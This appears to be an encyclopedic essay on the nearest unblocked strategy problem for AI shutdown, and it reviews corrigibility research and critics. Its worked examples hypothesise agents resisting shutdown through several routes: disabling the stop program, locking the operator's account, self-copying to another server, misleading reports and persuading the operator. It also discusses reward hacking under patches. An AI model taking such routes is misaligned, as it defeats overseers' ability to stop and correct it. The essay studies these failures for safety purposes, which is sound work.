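# The nearest unblocked strategy problem for AI shutdown

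## The shutdown problem and the practice of patching it

The nearest unblocked strategy problem is a difficulty in AI safety. When designers catch an AI system doing something harmful, they often forbid that specific action. If the system chooses its actions by searching for whatever best serves its goal, it may switch to the best action that is still allowed, which may be nearly the same and just as harmful. The problem would be most serious for shutdown, because people could not correct the other faults of a system that gets around its off switch, and there are a great many ways to get around one.

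The switch can be anything that lets the people responsible for the system stop it, such as a physical button, a typed command or a way to cut the power.

### Why staying on scores higher

Suppose a company sets an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) to copy 10,000 paper records into a database. The agent rates every outcome by a single number, called its utility, which here is the count of records copied. Because the agent can't be certain which outcome an option will lead to, it chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A system that searches for the highest-scoring option in this way is called an optimizer.

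An operator can stop the agent at any time by sending a command to a stop program on the same server. Suppose the agent estimates a 30 per cent chance that she will stop it halfway through copying 10,000 records. If it leaves the stop program alone, it can expect to copy 0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 8,500 records. Disabling the program would take as long as copying 100 records but would remove the risk, so the agent could then expect to copy 9,900. The difference of 1,400 records is the agent's shutdown incentive, which is what it gains, by its own standard of value, from avoiding shutdown.

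The agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown because its utility counts copied records, and it copies none while it is off. It doesn't need a fear of death or any other attitude to being off. The same reasoning applies if the utility counts profits or finished theorems, which is why Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, hold that an agent with almost any utility function has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes a shorter version from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", in which the reason to avoid dying is to fetch the coffee. Thornley, a philosopher, adds that readers who dislike talk of machines "wanting" things can read "wants" as "acts like it wants", and the argument still holds.

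The strength of the incentive depends on the case. If the agent thought the operator had only a 1 per cent chance of stopping it, it could expect 9,950 records by leaving the switch alone, and disabling the stop program would waste time. With these numbers, disabling the program is worthwhile only if the chance of being stopped is above 2 per cent. So from the claim about "almost any goal" we can infer which way the incentive tends to point, but much less about whether acting on it is worthwhile in a particular case.

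### What a solution has to do

Plenty of software has no shutdown problem. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could turn it off and couldn't stop them if it did. The problem arises with agents that understand they can be shut down and are able to interfere. Agents that always did what people wanted would also shut down on request, but Thornley thinks such agents could be hard to build, so he looks for a way to keep agents stoppable even when their goals are wrong.

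The shutdown problem, as Thornley states it, is the problem of designing an agent that meets three requirements:

1. it shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button;
2. it does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. it otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The second requirement includes the words "or cause" because the obvious repair can make the agent seek shutdown. Suppose the company tries to make shutdown attractive by crediting the agent with 20,000 records whenever the operator stops it. Being stopped is now the best outcome for the agent, so it gains by provoking the operator to stop it. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might do deliberate harm just to convince its programmers to press the button.

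The third requirement rules out an agent that never does anything, which would pass the first two. Thornley insists on it because, if the only agents that reliably shut down are useless, developers may choose to build useful agents that do not reliably shut down.

Soares and colleagues wanted something broader, an agent that tolerates or assists correction from outside, which they call "corrigible". Such an agent meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. An agent that always obeyed its switch but blocked every edit to its goal could satisfy Thornley's three requirements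 without being corrigible. Soares and colleagues studied the shutdown button because it is a small case of correction that they could write down mathematically. They did not expect anyone to use their methods to fit literal buttons to advanced systems.

### A rule added after the fact

Back to the records. The operator reads the logs, finds that the agent has disabled the stop program, and restores it. She then adds a rule: disabling the stop program costs the agent 5,000 records' worth of utility. A deduction of this sort is a penalty. A penalty is one kind of patch, and a flat prohibition or a signal given during training can serve as a patch too, provided it is aimed at one route around the switch or at some described class of routes. (A route is any course of action that makes shutdown less likely or less effective.)

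With the patch, disabling the stop program scores 4,900 and leaving it alone scores 8,500. If these were the agent's only options, it would go back to copying. But it could also lock the operator's account, which takes as long as copying 150 records, or set up a copy of itself on another server, which takes as long as copying 300. Or it could spend the time needed to copy 50 records on reports that make everything look fine, which would cut the chance of a stop from 30 to 10 per cent.

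| Option | Expected utility before the patch | Expected utility after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Disable the stop program | 9,900 | 4,900 |
| Lock the operator's account | 9,850 | 9,850 |
| Run a copy on another server | 9,700 | 9,700 |
| Send misleading reports | 9,450 | 9,450 |

The agent now locks the account. It collects 50 fewer records because of the patch, and the operator still cannot stop it. Disabling the stop program is a listed route, meaning that some patch covers it, and the other three routes are unlisted. All three score higher than leaving the switch alone, because the patch changed the score of only one action. That action scored well because an uninterrupted month yields more records, and this is still true after the patch.

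An agent's option set is everything it could do in a situation. (Thornley defines the term over lotteries, meaning probabilities of different courses of events, but the idea is the same.) The table lists only five options to save space. Thornley and Soares and colleagues between them mention several more, including promises, threats, blocking access to the power supply and building new agents that have no shutdown button. The modelled option set is the part of the option set that a designer has thought about or that a proof covers. The operator considered only that part when she wrote her rule.

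The gap between the two can be wide even for a search with no understanding of the world. Soares and colleagues recall a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell set out to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the better ones. One of the resulting designs met their test in a way they had not foreseen, by using the tracks of a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby personal computers.

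### Where the idea came from

*Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), credits Stuart Armstrong of Oxford with the first study of the shutdown button. *Corrigibility*, a paper by Armstrong and three MIRI researchers presented at a workshop in Austin in January 2015, considers patching and rejects it. The patches would be penalties for behaviors such as deceiving and manipulating people, blocking access to the button, and building agents without buttons. *Corrigibility* objects that an agent which expects its programmers to change its goal still gains if they believe the goal is already right. A penalty for deception then directs the agent's search toward unusual ways of influencing their beliefs that the penalty's definition of "deception" happens to miss.

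They also objected that a system that searches for ways to defeat its makers is badly designed even if it finds none, and that the right response is to build a system that does not run the search. They compared patching to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread. Their reasoning was about idealized agents, and no experiment supported the claim about penalties, but it contained most of the ideas that came later.

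Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the four, named the pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The article has no firm date, but the Arbital pages were written around 2015 to 2017, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, an introduction to them on LessWrong, the discussion forum that later took them over. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness and which plans to give people heroin. As its programmers penalize each plan, the AI switches to cocaine, then to a new drug that nobody has listed, then to paying humans to administer the heroin.

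In general, the agent in round *i* has a utility function *U<sub>i</sub>*, and the best plan it can find, *X<sub>i</sub>*, is one its programmers dislike. They add a penalty *P<sub>i</sub>*, which gives a new utility function *U<sub>i+1</sub>*, and the agent behaves acceptably until it becomes more capable and gains new options. The best plan under *U<sub>i+1</sub>* is then *X<sub>i+1</sub>*, which resembles *X<sub>i</sub>* but differs just enough to avoid *P<sub>i</sub>*. Yudkowsky expects this under certain preconditions, chiefly that the agent searches for what serves its goal and that the world is too complicated for anyone to describe all the alternatives.

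The table above leaves out an easily overlooked period in the middle of each round, when the agent behaves as the operator wants. If the record-copying agent did not yet know how to lock an account, start a copy of itself or write a persuasive report, it would have gone back to work after the first patch. The operator would have watched it behave for weeks and reasonably concluded that her rule had worked.

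An earlier draft, still in the revision history on LessWrong, called the problem "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor". It explains that the agent takes its next-ranked option because the programmers have ruled out the ones it ranked highest, not because it prefers whatever they dislike. A companion LessWrong entry calls difficulties of this sort "patch-resistant", meaning that a simple fix tends to make the problem reappear somewhere else.

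Armstrong restated the idea in a short post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* (2017), and gave perhaps the plainest reason to expect it. An AI that was attempting some behaviour was presumably attempting it because the behaviour scored well, so there are probably others close by that score well too. In Armstrong's example a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, receives a rule against breaking white vases, and next breaks a blue one. (Armstrong's remedy was to have the robot work out the general rule from the particular ones.)

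A reader replied to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* with a case from the early 1980s, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to help design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's rules of thumb led Lenat to consider using warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the rear. The tournament directors changed the rules for 1982 to slow this exchange. By Lenat's account, which the reply quotes, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, and one new loophole favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged so as not to slow the fleet. This is a real case of people patching rules against a search, though the evidence is one man's recollection of a game, and the search was done by a human and a program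 together.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher who wrote for Arbital, commented under Yudkowsky's article that the reasoning seemed basically right. But he thought nobody was likely to build a system that maximizes something subject to an improvised penalty, because the approach "looks totally doomed".

Improvised penalties have nonetheless found a use in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a running list of penalties meant to catch reward hacking, which is earning a high score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure. A judge checks individual responses against each penalty, and a new penalty is added only if it targets a behaviour clearly different from those already listed. In doubtful cases, the behaviour is treated as already covered. This keeps the list short, but a close variant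 of an old trick gets no entry of its own, so catching it depends on how broadly the judge reads the old entry. The operator who patches shutdown problems also adds a penalty for each fault they notice, although the penalties in the paper have nothing to do with off switches and are used in training rather than written into an agent's goal.

She could also forbid locking accounts, then copying, then misleading reports. Can any list of forbidden or permitted options ever be complete?

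Some researchers hope for a mathematical guarantee instead. Thornley expects a solution to include a proof that agents with preferences of a certain kind shut down when they should. Proofs need a manageable set of options, and Thornley's first theorem concerns a situation with exactly three actions, which are to leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Three are enough there because the theorem is meant to bring out a difficulty, which a small example can do. A proof of safety has to carry over to the agent's real situation, and one that considers only a handful of options may not hold for an agent that has thousands.

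## What makes a route the nearest unblocked one

The record-copying agent moved on to locking the operator's account because that was the best option her rule left open. More precisely, let *A* be the set of all the agent's options, and let *U*(*a*) be the expected utility of an option *a*. The listed set *L* contains every option that some patch covers. Each option in *L* carries a penalty *P*(*a*), and options outside *L* carry none. The agent chooses the option with the highest *U*(*a*) − *P*(*a*). If the penalties are large enough, this is the option with the highest *U* outside *L*.

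The agent's best option after patching may be acceptable, so the definition also needs a set *B* of the options that the designers meant to prevent. For shutdown, these are the harmful routes around the switch. The nearest unblocked strategy problem occurs when the agent's best option after patching is in *B* but not in *L*.

The wording of a patch determines what is in *L*, regardless of what its author intended. Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives an example in which programmers deduct a million points from an AI if it deletes its shutdown function or keeps the function from working. The AI leaves that function alone and writes another that restarts the AI after the shutdown is complete. The programmers then penalize continuing to run after a shutdown, so the AI builds a separate program to carry on its work while it is off. Even a billion-point penalty would not have prevented either workaround,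 because neither was covered by the rules in force at the time.

### Patching four routes in turn

Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 100 and being shut down before finishing at 0. If the agent leaves the switch alone, someone will press it with probability 0.4. The agent also has four routes around the switch, each of which takes some time and effort.

| Option | Cost | Chance of shutdown | Expected utility |
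|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 |
| Disable the switch | 2 | 0 | 100 − 2 = 98 |
| Have a helper program block the signal | 3 | 0.02 | 0.98 × 100 − 3 = 95 |
| Make a copy that finishes the task, at value 90, after a shutdown | 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 − 5 = 91 |
| Talk the operator round | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 |

The operator bans each route as she discovers it.

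| Routes banned | Agent's choice | Score | Loss from the latest ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Disable the switch | 98 | |
| Disabling | Helper program | 95 | 3 |
| Disabling, helper | Copy | 91 | 4 |
| Disabling, helper, copy | Talk the operator round | 89 | 2 |
| All four | Leave the switch alone | 60 | 29 |

The first three bans together take 9 points from the agent, and after each one it still gets around the switch. Nearly all the benefit of the list comes with the last ban. An operator who measured progress by the number of routes closed would think she was three-quarters done when the agent had lost very little.

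Now suppose she has overlooked a fifth route. The agent can slow the switch's response, so that the agent sometimes finishes the task before the stop takes effect. This takes 2 off its score and leaves a 0.3 chance of shutdown, so the route scores 0.7 × 100 − 2 = 68. That is lower than any of the four banned routes, but the agent takes it because it is above 60, and any single unlisted route above 60 would defeat the list in the same way.

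(The agent could also combine routes. Making a copy and talking the operator round would together score 93, more than either does alone. A ban on one of them catches the pair only if it applies to every plan that includes the banned act.)

### Similar in form, or next in the ranking

The "nearest" route can mean the one most similar in form to the blocked act or the one next in the agent's ranking. Here, the route most similar to disabling the switch is slowing it down, since both interfere with the same mechanism, but the agent ranks that route last.

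Discussions of the problem tend to conflate a plan's similarity to the blocked one with its closeness in score. Arbital defines the problem by saying that the next-best thing to do "may be a very similar thing" that escapes the penalty. This is a prediction that the two kinds of nearness will often coincide. There is reason to expect this because, as Armstrong points out, whatever made the blocked plan score well probably makes similar plans score well too. But the agent compares only scores, so the argument that it will get around the switch again holds even if its next-best plan looks nothing like the blocked one.

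Resemblance matters more to the designer than to the agent, because it affects which routes she thinks of. If she looks for variations on disabling the switch, she will probably find the slowed switch before the copy, although the agent would use the copy first.

An experiment at the games company Electronic Arts produced substitutes of both sorts. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, 2026) looked for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie of an ice hockey game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, to train an agent to score goals. They then stopped rewarding goals that used the same type of shot from within two metres of that agent's usual position, and trained a new agent. In each further round, they blocked the latest strategy as well as the earlier ones.

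In 20 training runs without blocking, the agents settled on two strategies, a snapshot from the left (9 runs) and a backhand from the right (11 runs). With blocking, ten rounds produced both of these and eight more. Some of the new strategies used almost the same position as an earlier one with a different type of shot, which is about as small a change as the rule allows. But some agents scored without shooting at all, which surprised the researchers. Every agent was trained from scratch with no information about earlier agents, so the similar strategies appeared because they scored, not because the agents were trying to stay close to a blocked strategy.

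The researchers blocked strategies to collect a varied set of them, and the game had no off switch. Given their results, the definition also needs a small correction, because a trained agent can get stuck on a mediocre strategy. Fuchs and colleagues suspected this had happened when one agent converged with a scoring chance below 10 per cent. A real system therefore takes the best unblocked option it *finds*, which may not be the best there is.

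### When a set of patches is enough

Let *s* be the best acceptable option, here leaving the switch alone, and suppose that no patch penalizes it. A set of patches is sufficient if, for every option *r* in *B*,

*U*(*r*) − *P*(*r*) < *U*(*s*).

The inequality is strict because an agent that is indifferent between *r* and *s* might do either.

A harmful route satisfies the condition if its penalty is larger than its advantage over *s*, or if it has no advantage. The list can therefore leave out every route that scores below 60, but it has to cover all the others, including any the designer hasn't thought of, because *B* is drawn from everything the agent could do.

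It doesn't take a very good route to beat 60. A route that costs *c* and leaves a chance *q* of shutdown scores 100(1 − *q*) − *c*, which is more than 60 whenever *c* < 100(0.4 − *q*). The agent would pay up to 40 points, two-fifths of the value of the whole task, to remove the risk entirely, and up to 20 to halve it. In general, if the chance of shutdown is *p* when the agent leaves the switch alone, finishing is worth *V* and being shut down is worth *S*, then an unlisted route pays when

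*c* < (*p* − *q*)(*V* − *S*).

Soares and colleagues prove a related theorem for an agent that acts, sees whether its programmers press the button, and acts again. An action that costs the agent something and makes a press less likely will still beat the default if the agent places a low enough value on being shut down. (Raising that value changes the incentive and blocks no particular route.)

### Bans, large penalties and small ones

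A ban removes an option from the agent's choices, while a penalty leaves it there at a lower score. Disabling the switch scores 98, so a penalty must exceed 38 to make it worse than leaving the switch alone. But any penalty above 3 moves the agent to the helper program, which scores 95. The logs would look the same whether the penalty was 4 or a million. When the operator sees that the disabling has stopped, she can't infer that her penalty is large enough to prevent it once the other routes are closed.

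Suppose instead that she lists all four routes and gives each the same penalty, with no fifth route available.

| Penalty on each route | Disable | Helper | Copy | Talk | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 85 | 81 | 79 | Disable the switch |
| 30 | 68 | 65 | 61 | 59 | Disable the switch |
| 50 | 48 | 45 | 41 | 39 | Leave the switch alone |
| Ban | – | – | – | – | Leave the switch alone |

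With a penalty of 30, the list is complete, but the agent still disables the switch because it gains more from doing so than it loses to the penalty.

A patch can therefore fail by covering too little or by being too weak. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats these as separate problems, calling the first "nearest unblocked neighbor" and the second "appropriate weight". An AI with an aversion to lying might find a way to take power without lying, in which case the aversion covered too little. Or it might decide that a lie is worth it this time, in which case the aversion was too weak. An operator can often tell which has happened by checking whether the agent did something listed and took the penalty or did something unlisted. The operator can then decide whether to extend the list or increase the penalty, since neither change fixes the other problem.

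In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write plans that scored well under the rules of 72 simulated institutions, in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, they added a written patch to close it. A plan that broke a patch scored zero, and every valid plan scored at least half a point, so weak penalties can't explain why the model kept finding loopholes. Patches often blocked the surface form of an exploit but left the underlying mechanism in place, and heavier penalties slowed the search without stopping it. A second language model simulated the outcomes, so the experiment is better evidence about how such a search behaves than about real institutions.

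Because small penalties fail, a designer might ban everything on the list or set every penalty at a million. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for something similar in training neural networks. They say a non-negotiable requirement should be a fixed limit, because a penalty lets it be traded against performance. One of their examples is to make cos *x* as small as possible, for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the right answer is *x* = π/6. If a penalty of *k* sin *x* replaces the limit, the best choice for any *k* below 1 is π/2, where sin *x* is 1 and breaks the limit. For any *k* above 1 it is 0, where sin *x* is well inside the limit but cos *x* is as large as it can be. No value of *k* yields π/6. They add that everyone can see when a stated limit is relaxed, while lowering a penalty can pass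 for routine tuning.

Carlsmith is warier of absolute bans. An AI that gives infinite weight to not lying might devote itself to reducing the probability that anything it does counts as a lie, and two absolute bans can conflict, leaving no option that satisfies both. Very large penalties cause similar trouble. If ordinary work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of accidentally interfering with the switch, a penalty of a million lowers the expected utility of working by 100 points. Doing the task without deliberately touching the switch then scores −40 instead of 60, and an agent that can score 0 by doing nothing will do nothing. Carlsmith's best guess is that prohibitions need a finite weight, heavy enough to outweigh the incentive to seek power and light enough to leave the AI useful. A prohibition of any weight still applies only to what it covers.

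### How it differs from reward hacking and Goodhart's law

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition of reward hacking that helps to place the problem. It compares a true reward with a proxy, the stand-in that the system is trained on, and calls the pair hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that they rank in opposite orders. Suppose a household wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values them equally, but rewards its robot only for the attic. The proxy then favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms, while the household prefers the opposite. If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, no two policies are ranked in opposite orders, so the pair is unhackable even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

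Whether a pair is hackable depends on which policies are under consideration. If the agent could only disable the switch or leave it alone, a penalty of 50 on disabling would make its ranking agree with the operator's, and the pair would be unhackable. If the agent could also use the helper program, the pair would be hackable again. A patch removes the disagreement among the options the designer considered, and the nearest unblocked strategy comes from outside those options.

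Reward hacking is still distinct from the nearest unblocked strategy problem, which concerns what a system chooses after someone has tried to fix it. A system can hack its reward before anyone has patched anything. The definition given by Skalse and colleagues also applies as soon as one pair of policies is wrongly ordered, even if the system would never choose either policy.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which designers usually have to revise, from flawed environments, in which they have to repair bugs or enforce rules they had left implicit, but adds that the boundary is fuzzy. Either kind of repair may cover only the exploit that prompted it. One reason to expect this, according to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is that an evaluator reduces a complicated human aim to a simple score, so very different behaviours,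 such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same score. They conclude that ad-hoc patches are not enough.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one form of the law with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone, even though height correlates only imperfectly with skill. In another form, hard optimization pushes a system into extreme cases where the correlation no longer holds. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), nobody formalized the law mathematically until recently; some of the resulting work found cases in which it fails.

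A patch can cause a Goodhart effect. Before the operator's first rule, the number of times the agent disabled the stop program was a fair measure of how much it resisted shutdown. After the rule, the count fell to zero but the agent kept resisting by other means, so the count was no longer a useful measure. The agent would have changed routes even if nobody had kept a count.

An optimum nobody foresaw is a more closely related problem. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who considers the options she can think of, sees that the one that scores highest by the AI's standard is good, and concludes that the standard is safe. The AI then searches a larger set and finds a bad option that scores higher. In 2009 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing what it senses, expecting this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky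 replied that the AI would gain more by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of data and then reveals the key, making data that had looked random suddenly easy to compress.

This sort of surprise can come before anyone has written a patch, and a nearest unblocked strategy doesn't have to be a surprise. For example, the operator may know that the agent could talk her out of shutting it down and still fail to write a rule that distinguishes manipulation from an honest progress report.

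### Cases that test the definition

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an agent that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the whole workplace because more water scores higher. Its makers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent moves less than that to build other agents, which build more agents and flood the workplace. Building agents is so unlike carrying water that this is hard to count as a nearest unblocked strategy under a definition based on similarity of form. Yudkowsky counts it as one, and it also fits the definition by ranking, because the new plan was the best one left and led to the flood that the rule was meant to prevent.

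In other cases the best remaining option is harmless. *Win by Silence* (2026) describes an optimizer that revised plans to raise an evaluator's score, and could raise it by leaving out necessary work. The researchers added a gate that withheld the score from a plan with missing work and listed what was missing. After a refusal, the next revision restored the work in 47 of 54 cases. As the theory predicts, the search moved to the next option that raised the score, which was usually an honest plan. However, plans that raised their scores by omitting work still turned up in 17 of the 26 test sets. The gate could also enforce only the obligations on its register, and a plan's passing didn't prove that the register was complete.

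Some harmless options make shutdown less likely. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra trouble to make sure a new subagent will accept correction, which helps convince its programmers that they can trust the agent itself. This has the same form as manipulation, since the agent gives up some utility and shutdown becomes less likely. Utilities and probabilities alone therefore don't determine which options are in *B*. Someone also has to judge which ways of reassuring the programmers are honest.

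Patches can also succeed outright. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking in language models, the models' true performance recovered and kept improving after a flat penalty was applied to every hack the detector recognized. The method depended on knowing during training which answers were hacks. Solving the problem remained a good way to earn reward.

A patch can cover far fewer routes and still succeed if the other routes take enough points off the agent's score. Suppose that in the worked example the helper program takes off 45 points, the copy 40 and talking the operator round 35. These routes now score 53, 56 and 55. Only disabling the switch beats the 60 points for leaving it alone, so banning that route sends the agent back to leaving the switch alone, although three routes remain unlisted. The ban succeeds by the condition above, but this depends on the 0.4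 chance that someone presses the switch. If the operator grows suspicious and the chance rises to 0.5, leaving the switch alone scores 50, and all three unlisted routes beat it. The ban then fails when the operator is most likely to need the switch, even though it is still in force and the agent has learned nothing new.

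## The argument, premise by premise

The agents in the worked examples all rank their options by expected utility, gain from staying on and know several ways around the switch. Researchers disagree about whether real systems will resemble them, and the critics object to different parts of the picture. The full argument has five premises:

1. The system chooses what to do by searching for what best serves its goal.
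2. After a patch, avoiding shutdown still serves that goal.
3. The world offers many routes with the same effect.
4. The patches cover only some of those routes.
5. As the system becomes more capable, it finds more of the routes that the patches leave open.

If all five premises are true, a patched system will keep avoiding shutdown by unlisted routes, perhaps after a period in which it has found none. Premises 1 to 4 are enough for a single failure if the system has already found an unlisted route that scores higher than leaving the switch alone. Premise 5 explains why failures would recur, and why one could come long after a patch seemed to have worked.

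Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem, which roughly match premises 1 to 4. First, the AI must be searching in a way that, if the designers block one plan, a similar plan can meet the criterion that favoured the original. This covers premise 1 and part of premise 2, since the criterion has to survive the patch. Second, the search must take place in a domain so rich that nobody can be certain of having described all the relevant alternatives, which corresponds to premises 3 and 4. Third, the AI must lack an exact specification of what people value in that domain. An AI that had one would already give shutdown its proper value, and premise 2 would be false. Premise 5 isn't among the preconditions, but the article's story about human happiness depends on it, because new options appear each time the AI in the story becomes more intelligent.

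The problem doesn't arise in noughts and crosses or chess, because each game fails to meet a precondition. If programmers penalize an agent for playing in the centre at noughts and crosses, they can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is equivalent to the centre. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its programmers can specify exactly which final positions count as a win, so they don't have to keep patching the program's definition of good play. An agent with a server account and an operator to talk to has more options than anyone can check, and nobody can give it an exact definition of improper influence over the operator.

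### Whether the system searches at all

Paul Christiano, who called ad hoc penalties doomed in a comment under the Arbital article, read Yudkowsky's concerns as an argument against building an AI that pursues an explicit and directly defined goal. He thought such a design would fail for many other reasons too, so he expected reasonable people to be working on something else. He therefore tended to say that he did not expect a difficulty like this to be a problem, while Yudkowsky called it a serious one, and he wasn't sure that the two of them really disagreed. He argued that designers who want something they cannot define explicitly have to build a system that doesn't maximize anything explicitly defined.

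Yudkowsky replied by looking for a claim on which they did differ. He suggested they might disagree about whether advanced agents will choose by consequences "or take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought such agents would. He expected Christiano to answer that "approval agents aren't like that". Christiano had proposed approval agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that approval agents would end up maximizing something once somebody worked out the architecture in more detail.

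An approval agent has to search for the highly rated action. It might search widely, generating a million candidate actions and picking the one with the highest predicted rating. If the overseer then marks down disabling the stop program, the agent's next choice could be an action that looks innocent to her and has the same effect. Or it might search narrowly, considering only a handful of actions that a conscientious employee would take, and so be unlikely to come across anything strange. Both are approval agents, and neither has an explicit goal. Christiano's objection therefore works against premise 1 only if the systems people build search narrowly, and his comment gives no reason to expect that they will.

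Premise 1 also applies to some systems that are bad at searching. Arbital gives the example of an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for no good reason. If its programmers forbid that move, the program may well move the queen to the left edge instead, because the cause of the mistake remains. But a system like this would produce only close variants of its old behaviour. If it were blocked from disabling its shutdown switch, one would not expect it to start a copy of itself on another server, because finding that option takes a search well beyond the blocked act. So the less a system searches, the more its workarounds are limited to close variants, which are the ones a designer is most likely to think of.

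### Whether avoiding shutdown still serves the goal

Premise 2 rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain things, including self-preservation, are useful for a wide range of final goals. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that none of the usual defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI systems would seek power and disempower humanity. His *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a more specific objection about off switches.

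The objection is that a system may have several final goals. Staying on may help it finish its task, but the system may also care about people's wellbeing or about respecting their wishes, and defying a shutdown request would set those goals back. So even if self-preservation serves one goal, it may not serve the goals as a whole. That depends on what the goals are and how much weight each one has, and Thorstad complains that the standard argument leaves both unstated.

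He illustrates this with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but once he has asked, it would rather drop the thing than keep it. An agent could likewise prefer staying on to shutting down, and still prefer shutting down to ignoring a request to do so. The request is also evidence, since people who urgently want a system to stop have probably seen something go wrong.

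Thorstad is mainly concerned with cases in which the system's actions would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. His objection is easier to accept in these cases, because even a modest concern for people would give the system an enormous reason to stop. An agent copying paper records has no such reason. If the operator wants to stop it because she needs the server for something else, its concern for her wishes alone has to outweigh its reason to finish copying.

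We can try out the weights on the agent from the earlier example, which values its finished task at 100 and scores 60 by leaving the switch alone. Suppose its second goal is to respect the operator's wishes, and it loses a fixed number of points whenever it does something it regards as defying her.

| The agent's second goal | Leave the switch alone | Best route around it | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
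| None | 60 | Disable the switch, 98 | Disable the switch |
| Respect, weight 20 | 60 | Disable the switch, 78 | Disable the switch |
| Respect, weight 40 | 60 | Disable the switch, 58 | Leave the switch alone |
| Weight 40, but persuasion doesn't count as defiance | 60 | Talk the operator round, 89 | Talk the operator round |
| Weight 40, with the task worth 200 | 120 | Disable the switch, 158 | Disable the switch |

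The third row is the case Thorstad has in mind. The agent still does better at its task by staying on, but its goals taken together favour leaving the switch alone, so premise 2 is false here. In the last two rows, the same goal with the same weight fails to protect the switch, in one because the agent's idea of respect is too narrow, and in the other because the task has become valuable enough to outweigh that goal. A second goal can fail in the same ways as a patch, though it probably covers much more.

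Thornley gives reasons to take both failures seriously. Suppose trainers reward an agent for not blocking someone's access to the button, until it reliably lets the person through. The agent may have learned a general aversion to interfering with the button, but it may just as well have learned an aversion only to that method, or to several methods if they trained against several. Nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to tell which, or to measure how strong the aversion is. It could hold throughout training and then fail after deployment, when the agent meets a larger opportunity than any it had seen before.

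Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion only if the system would otherwise resist requests to stop, and he thinks nobody has properly defended that assumption. A system that sometimes does what people don't want would not necessarily carry on towards a catastrophe after they had emphatically told it to stop.

The best reply to Thorstad starts from the fact that operators usually write a patch after something has gone wrong. If the record-copying agent disabled the stop program on Monday, its goals, as weighted then, favoured avoiding shutdown, and any respect it had for the operator's wishes was too narrow or too weak to prevent this. The operator's new rule makes one option worse but leaves the weights unchanged. Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against predictions about systems that nobody has seen misbehave, but much weaker against predictions about a system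 that has already got around its switch.

Even then, an incident can have an innocent cause. The agent may have mistakenly thought that an instruction to finish the job outranked the stop command, which is how Thorstad is inclined to read some of the experiments on language models. A clearer instruction might solve the problem, in which case premise 2 would be false. Goals that concern people can also favour staying on. A system that cares about patients' welfare and believes the person shutting it down is making a mistake has a reason to resist that a system that only copies records lacks.

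Premise 2 is easiest to defend if it claims only that staying on will still serve the system's combined goals in some situations the system is likely to meet. This is much weaker than a claim about "almost any goal", but one such situation can be enough for a failure.

### Many routes and a partial list

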